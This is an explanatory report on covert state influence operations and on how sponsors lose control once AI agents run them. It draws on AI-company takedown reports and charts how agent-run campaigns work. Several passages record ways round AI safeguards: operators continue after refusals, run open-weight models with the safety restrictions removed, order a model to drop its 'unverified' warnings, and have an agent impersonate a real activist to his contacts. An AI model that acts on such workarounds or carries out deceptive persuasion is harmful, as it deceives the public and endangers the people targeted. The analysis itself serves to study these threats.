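# Loss of control over state influence operations run by AI agents

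## Influence operations, their sponsors and the meaning of blowback

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a population or its leaders believe or do. Governments do much of this openly, through embassies and public broadcasters, but the operations discussed here hide who is behind them. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* likewise counts only efforts that rely wholly or partly on covert activity. The sponsor of an operation is the state body that orders it, pays for it or benefits from it, and the operator is whoever carries it out. For most of the last century operators were people: intelligence officers, exile groups, front organisations, journalists, and later commercial contractors. Since 2025 some sponsors have passed part of the work to AI agents, programs that can open accounts, write posts and adapt them with little human direction,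 and in 2026 agents ran a few campaigns almost entirely. Sponsors often lost control of campaigns run by people, and those older cases are the longest record of how delegated persuasion goes wrong.

Writers on propaganda classify it by how it presents its source, regardless of whether its content is true. White propaganda names its source correctly. The Voice of America, for example, broadcasts as the American government's station. Grey propaganda omits or blurs its source. Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to Eastern Europe, took CIA money through a front group, the Free Europe Committee, until 1971, according to *Worldwide Propaganda Network Built and Controlled by the C.I.A.* (Crewdson, 1977) in The New York Times. Black propaganda claims a false source. In 1941 British propagandists set up a radio station, Gustav Siegfried Eins, whose speaker posed as a disgruntled German officer broadcasting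 from inside the Reich. A social media account with an invented citizen's name and face also claims a false source.

### Two meanings of blowback

In August 1953 the CIA, with British help, overthrew Mohammad Mossadeq, the prime minister of Iran, in an operation codenamed TPAJAX. Donald Wilber, a scholar of Iran who had helped plan the operation, wrote the agency's secret history of the coup, dated March 1954. According to MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000), he had also overseen the operation's propaganda. One of the lessons in the history, quoted by The Intercept, was that officers who take on such work must never forget the risk of "blowback" on their own country, because hardly any other kind of operation is as explosive. This is the earliest known written use of the word in its intelligence sense, though officers may well have said it earlier.

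Blowback in this broad sense is any unintended harm that a covert operation brings on its own sponsor. Iran became the standard example. The 1953 coup secured the rule of the Shah, whose police state fell to the revolution of 1979, and in November of that year Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. How much of this hostility the coup caused is a matter of judgement, because 26 years of Iranian politics separate the two events. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1953 Overthrow of Iranian Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq* adds that the coup encouraged American presidents to approve other covert attempts to oust governments they disliked. A successful operation can therefore also harm its sponsor by leading it to expect further successes.

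By the 1970s CIA officers also used the word in a narrower sense. Crewdson described a network of newspapers, news services, publishers and broadcasters that the agency had partly controlled at various times, and which at its peak included more than 800 organisations and individuals. Former officers used "blow-back" for the risk that American reporters abroad would pick up false stories from these outlets and send them home as news. They said they had worried about this but could not prevent it. *The CIA and the Media* (Bernstein, 1977) reports that during the CIA's campaign against Salvador Allende in Chile, black propaganda sent out on the wire service from Santiago often appeared in American publications.

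"Propaganda return" here means the narrower kind of blowback, in which planted falsehoods reach the sponsor's own public, press or analysts. The harm in Iran came from people who remembered what had been done to them and acted on it decades later. Propaganda return requires no grievance or enemy, only a reader who believes the story and repeats it, and it can happen within days. The broad sense of "blowback" is now more common, and Chalmers Johnson's book *Blowback* helped popularize it. The book was published in 2000, the year Wilber's history leaked.

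### Why operators slip away from sponsors

Principal-agent theory, from economics, describes what happens when one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act on its behalf. In a covert campaign, the sponsor is the principal and the operator is the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the theory to software. One difficulty is hidden information, since an exile group knows better than any intelligence service how many followers it has. Another is hidden action, since a sponsor that pays the group to distribute leaflets cannot easily tell whether it did. These gaps matter more because sponsors and operators seldom want the same thing. For example, exiles want to go home and govern, while a contractor wants its contract renewed.

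A principal can close the gaps by monitoring more closely, but this takes money and time, and too much of it cancels the benefit of delegating. In a covert operation, everyone who checks on the work is also one more person who could reveal it. The declassified part of a later study of the Iran coup by CIA historian Scott Koch (CIA, 2018) describes a trade-off between involving people with relevant knowledge from the start, so that decisions are well informed, and involving as few people as possible, for security. In 1953 security took priority. Siegel (2018), summarising Koch, reports that the agency, with encouragement from senior officials, kept its own analysts from knowing what its officers were doing in Iran, and that intelligence briefings for the Eisenhower administration became less accurate as a result. This could happen without anyone lying to the White House.

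The case also shows that "the sponsor" is rarely a single decision-maker. The president delegated to the agency, the agency to its officers in Tehran, and the officers to Iranians, and information could be lost at each step.

### What an AI agent adds

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal without a prompt for each one. In Kolt's example, a chatbot can explain how to conduct a phishing campaign, while an agent can conduct it. Kolt attributes the difference to three additions. The agent plans by breaking a large task into smaller ones. It stores information outside the model and retrieves it for later steps. It also uses tools to send commands to websites and other software, for example to run a search, open a database or make a payment.

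AI agents change what the sponsor of an influence operation delegates. Delegation here means handing over decisions as well as labour. Staff who use a chatbot to translate posts they wrote themselves save some labour but still make the decisions. If the software picks the topics, the audience and when to post, the sponsor has handed over much of the judgement too.

The old problems apply fairly well to AI agents. Someone who deploys an agent in a new setting knows little beforehand about what it can do there, and may struggle afterwards to tell whether it did the job properly. Instructions are also incomplete. Kolt gives the example of an order to make a million dollars on a retail web platform from a stake of $100,000, which doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the methods. An order to reduce support for a foreign government's policy leaves at least as much unspecified, including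 whom to impersonate and which lies are too dangerous to tell. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system told to maximise one thing will often push whatever its instructions left out to an extreme.

The remedies apply less well to AI agents. Pay, promotion and the threat of prison work on people, but Kolt doubts that their equivalents would change how an AI agent does its task. Monitoring may also fail when the agent acts faster and on a larger scale than any supervisor can follow. But software can record every action it takes, which no exile group ever did, though how much this helps depends on whether anyone reads the record.

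Where the model runs determines who besides the sponsor can monitor a campaign and intervene in it. A hosted model runs on its maker's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the maker can examine how they use it, refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download in the form of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A sponsor can modify such a model and run it on private machines, where its maker can't monitor or control it. A state that uses a hosted model risks having a private company, perhaps in a hostile country, discover the campaign and cut off access to the model. Using an open-weight model removes that risk, but it also means the maker can't stop a campaign that has gone wrong, although social media platforms can still remove the accounts.

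### Four questions about control

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" for something more drastic. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. The paper also borrows the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss, in which the system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Something close to passive loss has already happened inside intelligence services that had no AI. But the definition requires a system to exceed its authorised limits, and covert campaigns have gone wrong without that happening.

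It is more useful to ask whether the sponsor of an operation can direct the operator, see what it does, stop it and contain the effects. Crewdson's account of the CIA's media network addresses all four questions. On direction, Tom Braden, the first head of the agency's propaganda work, admitted he had never been sure that "there was anybody in charge". On visibility, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith learned that the CIA was paying for a dismal political journal called *Quest* only after he arrived in India as American ambassador in 1961 and came across it. The journal was easy to stop, and the agency closed it when Galbraith gave the order. Former officers had given up on containing the effects, because any correspondent who read the paper could pick up a false story once it was in print.

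The answers can therefore differ within a single network, and good answers to the first three questions do not guarantee a good answer to the fourth. Suppose an editor on the payroll prints exactly the false report the sponsor ordered, tells the sponsor so, and stops when told to. If a foreign correspondent has meanwhile believed the report and cabled it home, the sponsor has no control over the story, even though it fully controls the editor. An AI agent that follows every instruction leaves its sponsor in the same position. Work on making AI systems obedient mainly affects direction and stopping. It might even make containment harder, because a sponsor that trusts its operator will probably attempt more. Disobedience can also be harmless to everyone but the sponsor, as when a contractor takes the fee and posts nothing.

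### How far an operation spreads

Containment calls for some measure of spread. The most widely used is the six-category Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020 while director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks.

| Category | Where the operation has reached |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
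| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media, which amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people, who amplify it |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

Investigators who uncover an operation seldom know what it was meant to achieve, so Nimmo based the Breakout Scale on things they can observe immediately and others can check. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. This makes the scale quick to apply but also limits it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign, and treats reach figures as useful only as a step towards estimating that change. Even Category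 Six is weak evidence of effect, because an operation qualifies by including a call for violence, whether or not anyone acts on it.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a different objection, that some operations do not seek a mass audience. It cites an April 2025 report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that a commercial service had used Claude to run fake personas promoting political narratives for paying clients. Such personas work by building relationships inside a community, so a campaign that uses them could succeed while scoring low on the scale. The scale is also of limited use for studying control, because it measures how far a story travelled but not whether its sponsor wanted it to go there. A falsehood counts as Category Four whether it is repeated by a newspaper in the target country or by one in the sponsor's own capital.

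### What exposed operations can prove

Knowledge of covert operations comes from archives, leaks and the reports that technology companies publish when they remove a campaign, all of which are biased samples. On Iran, Byrne (2000) reports that CIA personnel destroyed an unknown quantity of the files in the 1960s, without authorisation according to the US National Archives, and that the agency, when sued for two of its internal histories, released one sentence out of 339 pages. According to a later CIA study, the State Department also destroyed three quarters of the records for the period held by its office for Greece, Turkey and Iran. Wilber's history is public because a former official gave it to The New York Times. Wilber helped to plan the operation he describes, and the historian Mark Gasiorowski, in a commentary that Byrne reproduces, notes that he was not in Iran during the coup and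 relied on debriefing people who were. Gasiorowski nonetheless expected the history to contain few major errors.

Operations that go wrong are more likely to come to light than those that go to plan, and exposure is itself a failure for a campaign that depends on secrecy. Published cases therefore over-represent failure, possibly by a great deal. Suppose states run 100 operations and lose control of 20. If half of those 20 become public, but only one in ten of the other 80, the public record holds 18 cases, 10 of them failures. That implies a failure rate of 56 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Nobody knows how often each kind of operation stays secret, so the estimate cannot be corrected. Some failures must also be missing from the record, such as cases where a contractor posted nothing and was never audited.

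The known cases can still show that a kind of failure happens, and often how. For AI agents, the sample is further biased toward campaigns that use hosted models, because a company that hosts a model can find a covert campaign in its usage data and publish a report, as Anthropic did. A campaign that runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no trace in such a company's data, and outsiders learn of it only if a platform notices the accounts, someone leaks, or the operator makes a mistake.

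## State campaigns in which people direct the AI

Most of what outsiders know about how states use AI models for covert persuasion comes from the companies that host the models. In most of the state-linked cases these companies describe, the sponsor makes nearly all the decisions. A person sets each task, and the model translates, edits, drafts comments or turns notes into a report for a superior.

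OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), the company's first report devoted to such campaigns, is the baseline, though models have improved greatly since then. It covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, and found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased their audiences. All five mixed AI text with other material. None scored above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI increased volume and improved translation but did not solve the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

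### Chinese police and their contractors

The most detailed evidence of how a state sponsor works comes from a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to polish periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere.

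These claims come from an office describing its own work to its superiors, and OpenAI could check only some of them. In one case, the user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found that Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 on a rumour that he had died.

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts, including attacks on her attitude to immigrants and an effort to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which was already under way. The campaign included five of the six planned parts, leaving out praise for living conditions in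 Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI's investigators then searched for a hashtag from the status report and found it on X, on the blogging service Blogspot and on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, though one Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The user's reports also mentioned open-weight models running on local machines. According to one report, teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. There is therefore strong evidence that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, but only weak evidence on whether another language model took over the planning, since the user had already written an outline that a few colleagues could have finished.

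The campaign against Takaichi had almost no audience. The most popular YouTube video OpenAI found had four views, the most popular image on Pixiv had 108, and most of the posts on X drew no reaction. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so some of it had already disappeared when OpenAI looked. But the wider effort did just as poorly by the user's own figures. The unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments. An office has little reason to understate its successes to its superiors, so this number is more believable than most of the others.

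Harassment, by contrast, can succeed even if only the target reads it. According to the status reports, some dissidents posted less or stopped altogether. X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not establish whether the operators' complaints to the platform had caused this.

Contractors also do some of this work. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) covers two groups of accounts. OpenAI named the first "Data Center Bandwagon" and judged that its operators were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Writing in Chinese, they asked ChatGPT for English comments and images that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also had it polish work reports and write code to automate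 routine tasks. ChatGPT refused their requests for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons criticizing American trade and technology policy. The operators asked for the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

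OpenAI placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One and found that "Data Center Bandwagon" had not spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The company was not a neutral observer, because it depends on data centres and because a network of X accounts connected to the second group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. But a finding of almost no effect runs against OpenAI's interest in presenting the threat as serious, so it deserves more trust than the company's remarks on the campaigns' significance.

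The February reports had stressed Chinese models, and OpenAI could not say why Chinese operators used an American one. One possible reason, drawn from principal-agent theory, is that exposure harms the government client more than it harms a contractor's staff, who may use whichever tool writes the best English.

### A fake institute and seven fake journalists

Another approach is to create a source that looks independent and use it to persuade people. The International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel, published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's August report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that promoted the institute. The accounts used ChatGPT to write posts linking to the institute's website, replies to users of the newsletter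 platform Substack, and German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). They also used it to make logos for about a dozen Telegram channels and to summarise the channels' activity in Russian.

OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other publications, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". The text was probably a machine translation, since the usual name is the traffic-light coalition and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages.

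OpenAI did not name a Russian state body. It found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators. The evidence that people in Russia ran the promotion is good, but it is less certain who ran the institute as a whole. The Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while the institute's official accounts had few. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

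The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" relied on the credibility of real publications. OpenAI disclosed it, together with the Russian operation "Dark Clark", on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches to editors, draft internal reports and write batches of comments in English and Persian. One invented freelance writer, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warned Americans in a small Florida newspaper about the war with Iran. In *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, Mina (2026) also found the name in Middle East Monitor and on the American site Daily Kos. The operation's output rose after the war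 between the United States and Iran began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, but OpenAI identified no person or organisation behind them. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly said the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire. It is reasonable to infer from the subject matter and the location that the Iranian state was the client, but nobody has shown this.

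The audience is harder to measure here. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. Antoniuk notes that one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but perhaps only a small fraction of them saw any given piece. Getting published was easier in some places than in others. Daily Kos told NPR that the persona had posted in its community section, where anyone can publish without prior staff review. Middle East Monitor, by contrast, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

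Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for an operation like this one a few years earlier.

A smaller operation, which OpenAI called "No Bell" and which probably came from Russia, used the same method in Africa. One user wrote articles and social media posts with ChatGPT and sometimes pasted in a manager's corrections in Russian. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline and no credible evidence that he existed.

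### State newsrooms and a French advertising agency

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes four accounts that used Claude for editorial work in Russian state media. The company labels the case GTG-24015, where GTG stands for "generative threat group". One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Moldovan and Romanian news into Russian articles for Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. A contractor wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service, and an employee of a state-owned outlet prepared captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television.

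Anthropic is highly confident that Russian state outlets published and broadcast the results. It matched one text exactly to a post by Sputnik Africa and confirmed that at least one item had aired. People chose the sources, instructed the model and edited its output. In one case connected with Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as fact.

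Much of this was white propaganda, which openly names its source, as a report on Sputnik does. The concealment came afterwards, when several outlets repeated the same claim to make it seem independently confirmed. The Sputnik contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent. The former editor used repetition across outlets to spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

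A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran a daily news operation through the station Radio Lengo Songo. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner reported that the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence organisation that it believes came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023. The user supplied topics and talking points, and Claude wrote scripts and posts, drew up employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to keep. When the user wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the user attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. As with the plan against Takaichi, the campaign continued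 in altered form after the refusal.

In case GTG-54002, Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, along with a matching X account for each site and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some of them from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The campaign was close to one that agents run themselves, because the agency had set up fixed instructions that the model followed repeatedly, and nobody needed to write a new prompt for each article.

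LKM appears to have been selling a service that a state could have bought, and its political position changed depending on who was paying. Its 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo usually supported the Congolese government, which suggested that the clients had a stake in that country's conflict with Rwanda. But Anthropic could not identify the clients and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

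The table below also includes "Fish Food", a content operation connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. The AI companies assigned the Breakout categories themselves.

| Campaign | Source | Sponsor and confidence | What the AI did | What people kept | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber special operations | OpenAI | Chinese law enforcement, through an associated individual | Edited status reports; refused to plan the Takaichi campaign | Planning, posting, offline intimidation | Fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts passed 300 shares or comments, by the user's count |
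| Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI | Likely a private company with provincial government clients | Comments, images, work reports, some code | Choice of topics and targets | No meaningful spread |
| Tech and Tariffs | OpenAI | Likely aligned with the Chinese Communist Party; institution unknown | Comments, cartoons, work reports | Choice of topics; limits on what cartoons showed | Category One |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Operators very likely in Russia; no state body named | Promotional posts, replies, logos, summaries | The website, its index and copied articles | Low Category Three |
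| Bogus Bylines | Antoniuk | Operators apparently in Iran; client unknown | Polished articles, pitches, comments, reports | Running the personas; placing the articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; readership unknown |
| No Bell | OpenAI | Likely from Russia; sponsor unknown | Articles and posts | A manager's corrections; placement | Low Category Four |
| Fish Food | OpenAI | Accounts linked to Rybar; no state body named | Translations and batches of comments | Choice of topics; the posting accounts | Top of Category Three |
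| Russian state-media desks | Anthropic | Russian state media, high confidence | Articles, captions, scripts | Choice of sources, editing, broadcasting | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; at least one item on air |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Anthropic | Politology, which Anthropic places under Russian foreign intelligence | Scripts, posts, contracts, staff assessments | Topics and talking points | Category Four |
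| LKM | Anthropic | Commercial agency; no government direction found | Wrote and rewrote articles in bulk | Standing instructions, sites, political line | Category Two; at least 8,913 articles, little engagement |

### Why more output has seldom meant more audience

A campaign's audience depends on how many items it publishes and how many people see each one. AI makes it easier to publish more items but does little to increase how many people see each one. A new account has no followers, and a new website has no regular readers, however many articles it carries. LKM published about 127 articles per site, and most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

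"Fish Food" comes close to a controlled test of this. A user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six posts are a small sample, and their wording differed, so the result is not a precise measure of how much the followers mattered. But the same model wrote all six in the same batch, so the quality of the AI is unlikely to explain a difference in views of more than 2,000 to one.

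Operators can try to build a following, but this takes time, and platforms may delete the accounts first. They can also have their fake accounts comment on one another's posts, which makes the accounts look active but adds no real readers. Placing articles in established outlets seems to work better. NPR reports that when OpenAI looked into the campaigns its users had described, those aimed at established media appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The AI's writing probably also helps most with these articles, because an editor deciding whether to accept one reads it more closely than someone scrolling through X reads a post.

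The Russian state-media desks and Radio Lengo Songo already had followers, broadcasting equipment and working newsrooms before they used Claude, so they did not have to find an audience. The desks are an exception because their AI output reached an audience that the state had spent years paying for. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state outlets distributed the content, through channels that included radio and global television. The AI let one employee produce far more than before, but the evidence does not show that it brought in more viewers. Anthropic reported views for only one matching Telegram post, which had about 2,000, and could not tell what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

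Breakout categories are a poor guide to audience size. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet "Fish Food" stayed in Category Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its material. "No Bell" reached Category Four by getting articles onto African news sites. But its largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, and nobody knows how many people read the articles.

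Some of the figures are also low because the companies stopped campaigns early. Anthropic often detects a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and believes it stopped LKM before the network could build an audience. No one knows what LKM would have achieved with another two years. Early intervention does not explain the Chinese police unit's results, which were dismal by its own count even after it had run campaigns for years.

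### What an AI company can and cannot see

A company that hosts a model can see users' instructions, the documents they upload and the drafts they receive. These often reveal more than anything on a social media platform, where the first visible sign of a campaign is the finished post. OpenAI saw the plan against Takaichi about two weeks before it saw evidence that the campaign had begun. It could also read internal reports on operations that had used no ChatGPT text.

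Once operators copy a text out of the chat window, the AI company has to search for it as an outsider would. Anthropic says it loses visibility when an operation goes live and then relies on public sources, data from other companies and published research. Investigators typically look for online posts that match the model's output word for word. A match shows that someone published the text but not how it got there. OpenAI found the "Fish Food" comments on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar, and could not confirm how they got there.

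The company also sees only its own part of the work. In the case of the International Burke Institute, it saw the advertising, while the website consisted largely of copied articles. When a contractor does the work, the account belongs to the contractor, and the client may never be mentioned in the conversation. This is why the customers of LKM and of "Bogus Bylines" remain unknown. Outsiders sometimes supply the missing information. A lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook, started the "No Bell" investigation, and a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the radio station in Bangui.

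The companies publish only part of what they see. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it found, and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

Operators can also avoid hosted models. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, identified two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 with their safety restrictions removed. A Russian network called CopyCop was probably running them on its own servers to write articles.

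## Campaigns that AI agents run from account creation to posting

LKM, the French advertising agency, didn't have to write a prompt for every article, but people still chose its websites, accounts and political line. An AI agent can make more of those choices, including which account should post, whom it should answer and what to try next if nobody responds. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe a few campaigns in which a model made such choices. They ranged from one in which Claude decided whether a fake account should comment on a post to one in which, according to American officials, agents did nearly everything.

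### The cycle of an agent-run campaign

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next unless other software stores it, so an agent-run campaign depends on files. A person writes the goal into a file of standing instructions, which the agent reads whenever it starts work, and other files hold notes on each invented persona. The agent then obtains or selects accounts, posts from them, collects the reactions and adjusts its next posts in response. The table combines what several public cases show about each step.

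| Step | What a person still decides | What passes to the model | Where the cycle breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and standing instructions | The aim, the target audience, forbidden topics | How to apply the aim to events nobody foresaw | Instructions go out of date or omit something important |
| Persona memory | The persona's nationality and politics | What the persona would say about a new subject | A mistake in the notes reappears in later posts |
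| Accounts | Budget and platforms | Names, biographies, which account to use | Platforms remove the accounts |
| Posting | Sometimes, final approval | Wording, timing, whom to answer and whom to ignore | Few people see the posts |
| Reading reactions | Which numbers count as success | What the reactions mean | The campaign's own accounts produce many of the reactions |
| Adjusting | When to end the campaign | The next topic, tone or audience | Likes and views do not show whether anyone changed their mind |

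In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that operators increasingly keep their guidance in such files, and that some reused the same text almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One example is an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Anthropic linked the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. One user ran a Claude persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, and a master file gave it the same mission every time, to dismantle the Brotherhood worldwide. The wider operation included about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council.

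A sponsor that keeps its standing orders in a file doesn't have to repeat them, but each order stays in force until someone edits the file. If the sponsor's policy changes, a human subordinate might notice and ask whether an old order still applies, but an agent that knows the policy only from the file has no reason to ask. Anthropic observed that people who share such files can produce content without coordinating or even knowing one another. Anyone who copies a file also copies its mistakes.

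A campaign can run unattended even when the AI model makes few of the decisions. In Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts. All of them favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, though Anthropic found no sign that the party was involved. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube well in advance. The system ran with little day-to-day supervision, but the program's author had already fixed the political line, the format and the schedule, so the model decided little beyond the details of each story.

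The last two steps of the cycle are the hardest to hand over to agents, because a campaign rarely receives a clear signal of success, whereas hackers do. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer did. An agent running an influence campaign can count likes, but they may come from the campaign's own fake accounts. Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's dashboards tracked the likes and views that its roughly 1,000 fake accounts generated. For one senior official's account, the dashboard showed figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify. An agent that adjusted its posts to such figures would mostly learn how its own network behaved.

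### A model that chose whether to comment

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) disclosed the commercial network mentioned earlier, which sold "influence as a service". Its operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook and gave each one a persona with a political alignment. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. It also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images. According to Candid.Technology, the system recorded each persona's attributes, its past engagement and the themes it had promoted.

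Ignoring a post is a small decision, but Claude made it by judging whether a reply would suit the persona and the client's interests, without anyone reviewing the options. A simple bot that reposts every message with a certain hashtag, by contrast, follows a rule that a person wrote. People still found the clients, chose the political narratives and assigned the personas their views. Anthropic called the arrangement semi-autonomous.

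The network engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure includes every account the personas interacted with, even if they only liked a stranger's post and the stranger never noticed. No content went viral, but the operator was trying to build long relationships around moderate political views rather than reach a mass audience.

Anthropic thought the narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a state client. The clients' interests varied, and Candid.Technology lists European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests among those the accounts supported or attacked. If one of the clients was a government, it would have instructed the firm, which then instructed Claude. The government would have had to rely on the firm's account of what the personas were doing, and the firm had left thousands of small choices to Claude.

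### "Viktor", the agent that impersonated an activist

A network linked to an Iranian opposition group used an agent to talk privately with people who thought it was a man they knew. Anthropic, which labels the case GTG-84006, connects the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled movement, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media. No state is known to have sponsored the operation, but a state service could set up the same kind of system.

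The users shared a platform called "Viktor", which ran on Claude. Each workspace had long-term memory files, and over time the users added lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. These files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session.

The users also had the agent clone the personal Telegram account of a real activist and told it, in Persian, that it was now that man. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. The impersonating accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operation used 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens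 of people in Iran. It also gathered material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

People still supervised part of this work. A committee approved material, and drafts passed from content correctors to managers. A committee can review articles before publication, but it can hardly read every reply in a live conversation, and Anthropic does not describe how approval worked for conversations. The closest supervision may therefore have covered the least dangerous output. A careless message to someone inside Iran who has been arrested before could put that person in danger, while a clumsy article makes the movement somewhat less credible.

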